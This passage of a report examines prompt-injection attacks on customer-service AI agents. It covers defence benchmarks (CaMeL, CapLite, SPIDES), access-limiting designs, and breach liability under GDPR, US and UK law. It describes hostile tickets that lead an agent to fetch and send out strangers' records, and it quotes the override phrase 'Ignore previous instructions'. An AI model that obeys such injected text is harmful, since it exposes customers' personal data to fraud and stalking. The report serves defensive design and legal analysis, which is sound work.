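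In the test with GPT-5.5, CaMeL had a measured drawback and no measured benefit, since none of the 949 attacks worked even without it. That isn't a good reason to leave CaMeL out, because it can also protect against attacks that nobody has tried yet, and a benchmark of known attacks can't measure that protection.

CaMeL prevents more attacks when the model is small, but it also prevents more ordinary work. In Xu and colleagues' tests of 15 models, 2,322 of 13,935 attacks succeeded without protection and 20 succeeded with CaMeL. But one model failed to produce a runnable program in 68% of attempts. CapLite, which doesn't require the model to write a program or a policy, stopped all the attacks. Agents using it completed 28.1% of the ordinary tasks, slightly more than with CaMeL but less than half as many as without protection.

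CaMeL also makes more calls to the model, and repeats some of them when a program fails:

| Test | Measure | Without protection | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Tokens per task | 28,000 | 93,700 |
| *ActGuard* | Seconds per task, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 54 | 212 |
| *AttriGuard* | Seconds per task, Gemini | 11 | 165 |
| *AttriGuard* | Seconds per task, Llama | 14 | 105 |

The times come from *ActGuard* (2026) and *AttriGuard* (2026), which propose competing defences. A customer in a live chat wouldn't wait three minutes for a delivery date, but an employee might accept that delay for a batch of tickets processed overnight. CapLite used 17,100 tokens per task, fewer than the unprotected agent, so strict control doesn't have to require more computation.

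*ActGuard* also contains the worst result for CaMeL. On the AgentDyn benchmark, no attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it completed no tasks under attack, while the unprotected agent completed 35%.

SPIDES did better, completing between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary browser tasks, depending on the model. With two of the five models, it completed more than the unprotected agent, partly because it hid passwords and suspicious messages that would have made the provider's safety filters refuse the task. It needed an average of 1.84 user approvals per completed task, and the researchers assumed the user always decided correctly.

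### One hijacked chat, counted again

The shop can combine the cheaper measures. The table shows how many other people's records one successful injection could expose, assuming the employee's agent uses a manager's login. Each row adds a measure to those above it.

| Design | Customer chat | Employee's agent reading a hostile ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Shared account or manager's login, 100 records a call, 20 calls | 2,000 | 2,000 |
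| One record a call, three calls | 3 | 3 |
| Lookup fixed to the chat login or the ticket's customer | 0 | Up to 1 |
| Replies only to the email address in that customer's record, and no other outbound channel | 0 | Up to 1, but it doesn't reach the attacker |

The remaining record in the last column belongs to a neighbour whose email address the attacker typed into the contact form. The agent fetches her record and follows the hostile instruction, but it can send its reply only to her, so the attacker receives nothing and she gets a puzzling email about a parcel.

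If the lookup returns only an order's status and delivery date, a mistake in one of these controls would expose much less. The shop could let an employee who needs a phone number open the full record in the ordinary CRM.

These protections work even if the model doesn't recognise the attack, but they depend on the shop's own code being correct. A bug that let a visitor change the customer number in his session would bring back the original problem, and a database administrator's stolen password would get around the protections in all four rows. But these are familiar security problems, and programmers can test for them in ways that they can't test a model's judgement.

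The shop might still use CaMeL or labels for agents that read tickets and need wider access, for instance to check whether several complaints concern the same faulty product. In the public chat, these defenses would add delay and expense to a system that already can't reach anyone else's record.

### Do strict limits defeat the purpose of an agent?

Companies buy agents to handle requests that nobody planned for, and strict limits can prevent this. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most failures under CaMeL came from having to write the plan before seeing the data. For example, a request to work through today's to-do list is hard to plan without reading the list. An ordinary agent that finds an unexpected problem can look something else up, while CaMeL can take only the steps its program allows.

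The objection is strong against fixed plans but much weaker against limits on whose records the agent can reach. The furniture chatbot's tasks are mostly things a customer could do on the shop's website without seeing anyone else's account. An assistant restricted to her record can still interpret a badly worded question, identify two of her orders that should go together and suggest a different delivery day. It can also choose its own steps and change its plan partway through.

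Some support work does require other customers' records. A customer may ask about a gift that her brother ordered, and an employee investigating fraud may have to compare dozens of accounts. The shop can see how common such cases are by counting how many customers' records its employees needed for each of last month's tickets. If 95% of the tickets needed only one customer's records, the agent can handle those under the strict rule and pass the other 5% to a person.

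Sales agents are harder to restrict. A company may want one to read enquiries from strangers, compare them with existing customers and write to people who aren't yet in the CRM. This job combines untrusted text, private data and new destinations, and a rule limiting the agent to a single customer's record would stop much of it. The company can have someone approve each email, or let the agent write to strangers without access to existing customers' records. If it does neither, it is relying on the model not to be fooled.

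## Who is responsible when an assistant leaks customer records?

When an attack succeeds, most of the harm falls on the customers, who had no say in how the company built its assistant. A name, phone number and order history are enough for a convincing fraud. A thief can phone a customer about a parcel she is expecting, quote the order number and ask for a small delivery charge by card. He might also use the details to answer another company's security questions and take over her account there.

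The number of leaked records is a poor guide to the harm, because some records are more sensitive than others. An order history can reveal an illness or a pregnancy, and an address can put a woman in danger if a violent former partner gets it. Moving house is also much harder than changing a leaked password. Nobody seems to have measured the harm from assistants' leaks separately, but a stolen address is equally useful to a thief whether it came from an assistant or another source.

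### The operator's duties in Europe

The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, places most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. A "processor" handles the data on the controller's behalf. The shop is the controller of its customer records, whether an employee or a model reads them. The UK has kept a very similar law.

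Under the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to, among other things, the unauthorised disclosure of personal data. It can be accidental, as when the model gets an order number wrong and shows an honest customer a stranger's address.

The shop must also have security appropriate to the risk, taking into account the state of the art and the cost. The EU's Court of Justice explained this duty in December 2023, in a case about the theft of millions of people's data from Bulgaria's tax agency. The court held that a successful attack doesn't prove that the security was inadequate, but that the controller has to prove it was adequate. It also accepted that a well-founded fear of misuse can count as damage, so a customer may have a claim before anyone misuses her data.

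Appropriate security has to allow for the known risk that a model can be fooled. An operator might fairly defend the model's mistake by arguing that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, but that argument is a poor defence of the decision to let the model search 200,000 records.

After a breach, the GDPR gives the controller 72 hours to notify the regulator, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk to them is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. For the shop, the likely answers are:

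| Event | Personal data breach? | Tell the regulator? | Tell the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visitor extracts the system prompt | No | No | No |
| The assistant invents ten customers | No | No | No |
| An honest customer sees a stranger's delivery date | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| An attacker copies 2,000 names, addresses and order histories | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A man obtains his former partner's new address | Yes | Yes | Yes |

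The 72 hours start when the controller becomes aware of the breach. The EDPB's *Guidelines 9/2022* (2022), from the board of European data-protection regulators, takes this to mean when the controller is reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. Suppose a stranger emails the shop on Monday to report that its assistant gave him someone else's record, and the shop confirms this from its logs at noon on Tuesday. The shop has until noon on Friday to report the breach, and can send missing details later. A shop without logs may never become reasonably certain, but it would struggle to prove that its security was adequate.

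These rules may soon loosen. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, agreed to seek rules that would require notice to regulators only for high-risk breaches, with a 96-hour deadline. This is not yet law, because the Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, according to *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

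### Notification in the United States

The United States has no general federal law on breach notification. Every state has its own, and the customer's state of residence usually determines which one applies. A shop with customers across the country may have to comply with dozens of them after a single leak.

Most of these laws cover a narrower range of data than the GDPR. California's applies to a name combined with more sensitive data, such as a social security number, medical information, or a card number with any code needed to use it. It also covers an email address together with its password. Since January 2026, companies have had 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the Californians affected. If more than 500 are affected, the company must also send the state's attorney general a copy of the notice.

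If an attacker copied 2,000 names, addresses and order histories, the shop would probably have to notify a European regulator within three days, but it might not have to tell its Californian customers. California's law would apply if the records included usable card details, as they did in Tenable's test of a travel agent.

Federal rules cover particular industries. For example, health-care providers and insurers have up to 60 days to notify patients, and many lenders and other nonbank financial firms must report a breach affecting at least 500 people to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 30 days.

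### Is the operator or the vendor liable?

Regulators have refused to treat an agent's autonomy as an excuse. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, wrote in January 2026 that organisations "remain responsible" for the data-protection compliance of the agentic AI they deploy. *Agentic artificial intelligence*, a February 2026 guide from the AEPD, Spain's regulator, treats an agent as another means of processing data, so the controller who chooses it must manage its risks.

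The vendor's legal role depends on what it supplies. According to the AEPD, a company that provides the whole agent as a service is a processor if it handles the controller's customer data. If the shop downloaded a model and ran everything on its own computers, it would have no outside processor to share responsibility with.

A controller is liable for damage caused by processing that breaks the GDPR. A processor is liable only if it broke a duty the law places on processors or acted against the controller's lawful instructions. Either can avoid liability by proving that it was "not in any way responsible" for the event. When both are responsible, a customer can claim the full amount from either one. If the controller pays €100,000 and the processor was 30% responsible, the controller can recover €30,000 from the processor.

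Vendors have blamed some reported leaks on the operator's configuration. That argument is strong when the operator made the dangerous choice, for instance by connecting a public chat to an account that can read the whole CRM. The AEPD expects a controller that sets up its own agent to decide which services the agent can reach and to examine the suppliers' terms. The ICO cites connecting an agent to databases it doesn't need as an example of poor implementation.

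A vendor can't blame the operator's configuration when the vendor's own control fails. An operator that turned on a list of trusted web addresses did not configure the DNS lookups that bypassed it. The security duty also applies directly to processors, so a vendor can't meet it by pointing to its customer's duty.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the vendor's default setting was unsafe. The operator could have changed the setting, but the vendor chose it for thousands of companies and probably knew more about the attack. The vendor has a reasonable defence against the operator if it gave a clear warning, but a much weaker one if it left the safer setting off and mentioned it deep in the documentation. Either way, blaming the default doesn't help the operator against its own customers, because the operator was responsible for the configuration.

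An operator might also argue that the vendor's agent broke its instructions by emailing customers' records to a stranger, since the system prompt included an instruction to protect their privacy. The vendor could reply that it ran the software as agreed and that the operator knew the model could make mistakes. No court seems to have decided this question.

Lewis Silkin's *ICO tech futures report agentic AI* (2026) advises companies to specify in their contracts who handles security and breaches. A contract can determine which company ultimately pays, but it can't remove a customer's right to compensation.

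### What *Moffatt v. Air Canada* decided

People often cite a Canadian case as proof that companies are responsible for their chatbots. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page of the website stated, correctly, that the airline did not accept applications after travel, and Air Canada refused to refund him the difference.

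In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" because it implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there. It ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of 650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

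Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, so he had to show that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that it carelessly gave him false or misleading information, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. A customer whose address leaks can't make that claim, because the assistant gave her no information to rely on and what it told the attacker was true. She needs a different legal basis, such as data-protection law, negligent security or a broken promise of confidentiality.

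The case is also a weak precedent. It was a small claim, decided on written evidence by a body whose decisions don't bind courts, and Air Canada never produced the contract terms it relied on. It involved no attacker, so the tribunal didn't have to consider how far a company is responsible for a chatbot that an outsider has manipulated. Still, the tribunal refused to treat the chatbot as a separate legal entity, which would be useful to a leak victim, and regulators take the same view.

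### Has the attacker broken the law?

The main US anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court cleared a police officer of this crime after he took money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use. The court considered whether he had access to that part of the system (whether the "gates" were up or down), regardless of his motive.

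In *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, the law professor Kilovaty (2024) argues that prompt injection can be unauthorised access because the attacker deliberately gets past a restriction built into the software. Kilovaty compares it to SQL injection, which the legal scholar Orin Kerr considers illegal. The paper is mainly about chatbots that produce dangerous content, but its argument fits customer records better because the attacker plainly obtains information that already exists in a database.

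It is less clear that the shop's first design had a gate, since it relied on the privacy sentence alone. Kilovaty cites Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and acknowledges that the distinction is hard to apply to AI. A defence lawyer would call the privacy sentence a speed bump. The CFAA may therefore protect an operator least when its security is weakest. But a website open to SQL injection also lacks an effective barrier, so a visitor who knowingly overrides the privacy rule to copy strangers' records could well be guilty.

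In *Ignore Prior Instructions*, Khanna, then an undergraduate at Cornell, argues that the Act doesn't currently cover indirect injection because nobody bypasses an access restriction. The attacker only writes text where he is allowed to, such as in a contact form, and the agent then opens the records with valid permission. Khanna wants Congress to extend the Act to cover manipulating an authorised system into going beyond what its user intended.

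A 2026 appeal ruling complicates this argument. Amazon had won a temporary order against Perplexity, whose AI assistant shops on Amazon for its users, but the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned it on 4 August. The court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" under the Act, and held that its users were the ones accessing Amazon's computers (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

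If an agent is only a tool, a prosecutor could argue that the author of a hostile ticket used it to open the records, much as someone who emails a virus uses the virus. The defence could reply that the agent's user was the employee, who had permission. The judges didn't settle this, because they limited their ruling to the facts before them and said they were not setting a general rule for agents. The prosecutor seems to have the better argument, since only the attacker intended the search.

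The value of the records can affect how serious the charge is. According to Kilovaty, taking information worth more than $5,000 is likely to be a felony. A theft of 2,000 records would pass that threshold if they were worth more than $2.50 each. Prosecutors may also be able to use fraud laws, which fit someone who lies to get a neighbour's address better than a law against unauthorized computer access does.

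The UK's *Computer Misuse Act 1990* applies more easily to indirect injection. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access to data that they know is unauthorised. They don't have to log in to anything themselves. Someone who fills in the shop's form so that its agent will fetch other customers' records has caused a computer to perform a function with that intent.

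In a British case, the dispute would more likely be about what the visitor knew. He could claim that he took the assistant's answer as the shop's permission. That might be believable if he had politely asked about a neighbour's parcel, but much less so if he had typed "Ignore previous instructions". The phrase may therefore be more useful as evidence for a prosecutor than as a way to filter out attacks. UK data-protection law also makes it an offence to knowingly or recklessly obtain personal data without the controller's consent, subject to some defences, whether or not the person misused a computer.

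### Guidance and enforcement in 2025 and 2026

By early December 2026, no regulator or court appears to have published a penalty or judgment against a company because an outsider tricked its AI assistant into disclosing customer records. Spain's investigation of a breach concerns an AI agent that allegedly broke in from outside. The law firm Kilpatrick cites a complaint filed in Massachusetts in June 2025 as an early test, but the complaint alleged that someone used prompt injection to extract trade secrets, not personal data.

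Regulators have acted on other problems with AI. In July 2026, Italy fined the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI €158,000 for failings that included poor privacy information, as Piscioneri reported in *Italy privacy watchdog fines Character.AI owner over age-check failures*. On 1 December, after many breach reports, Denmark's regulator, Datatilsynet, announced a sharper focus on the unintended use of personal data in public AI tools. *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026) concerns companies' and public authorities' own use of such tools, not instructions from an attacker.

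The Spanish guide comes closest to the shop's situation. The AEPD describes a customer-service agent that stores details of past cases in a shared memory, and warns that injected prompts could reveal other customers' or employees' data. It also adopts a version of Meta's Rule of Two as a minimum. As an example of a configuration nobody should allow, it describes an agent that reads emails from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and acts without supervision. An operator in Spain that ran such an agent after February 2026 would have trouble convincing the regulator that its security was appropriate.

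The guide can't show how large a penalty would be, but a recent case that didn't involve an AI assistant gives some idea. In November 2026, Rijo (2026) reported in *Italy fines Wind Tre €1.7m over breaches that exposed 365,000 customers* that Italy's regulator had fined the telecoms company after fake technical-support calls and 2 million automated data requests. The breaches leaked the payment data of 41,359 people. The fine was about €4.70 per exposed customer, and Wind Tre had 30 days to report how it had fixed the security gaps.
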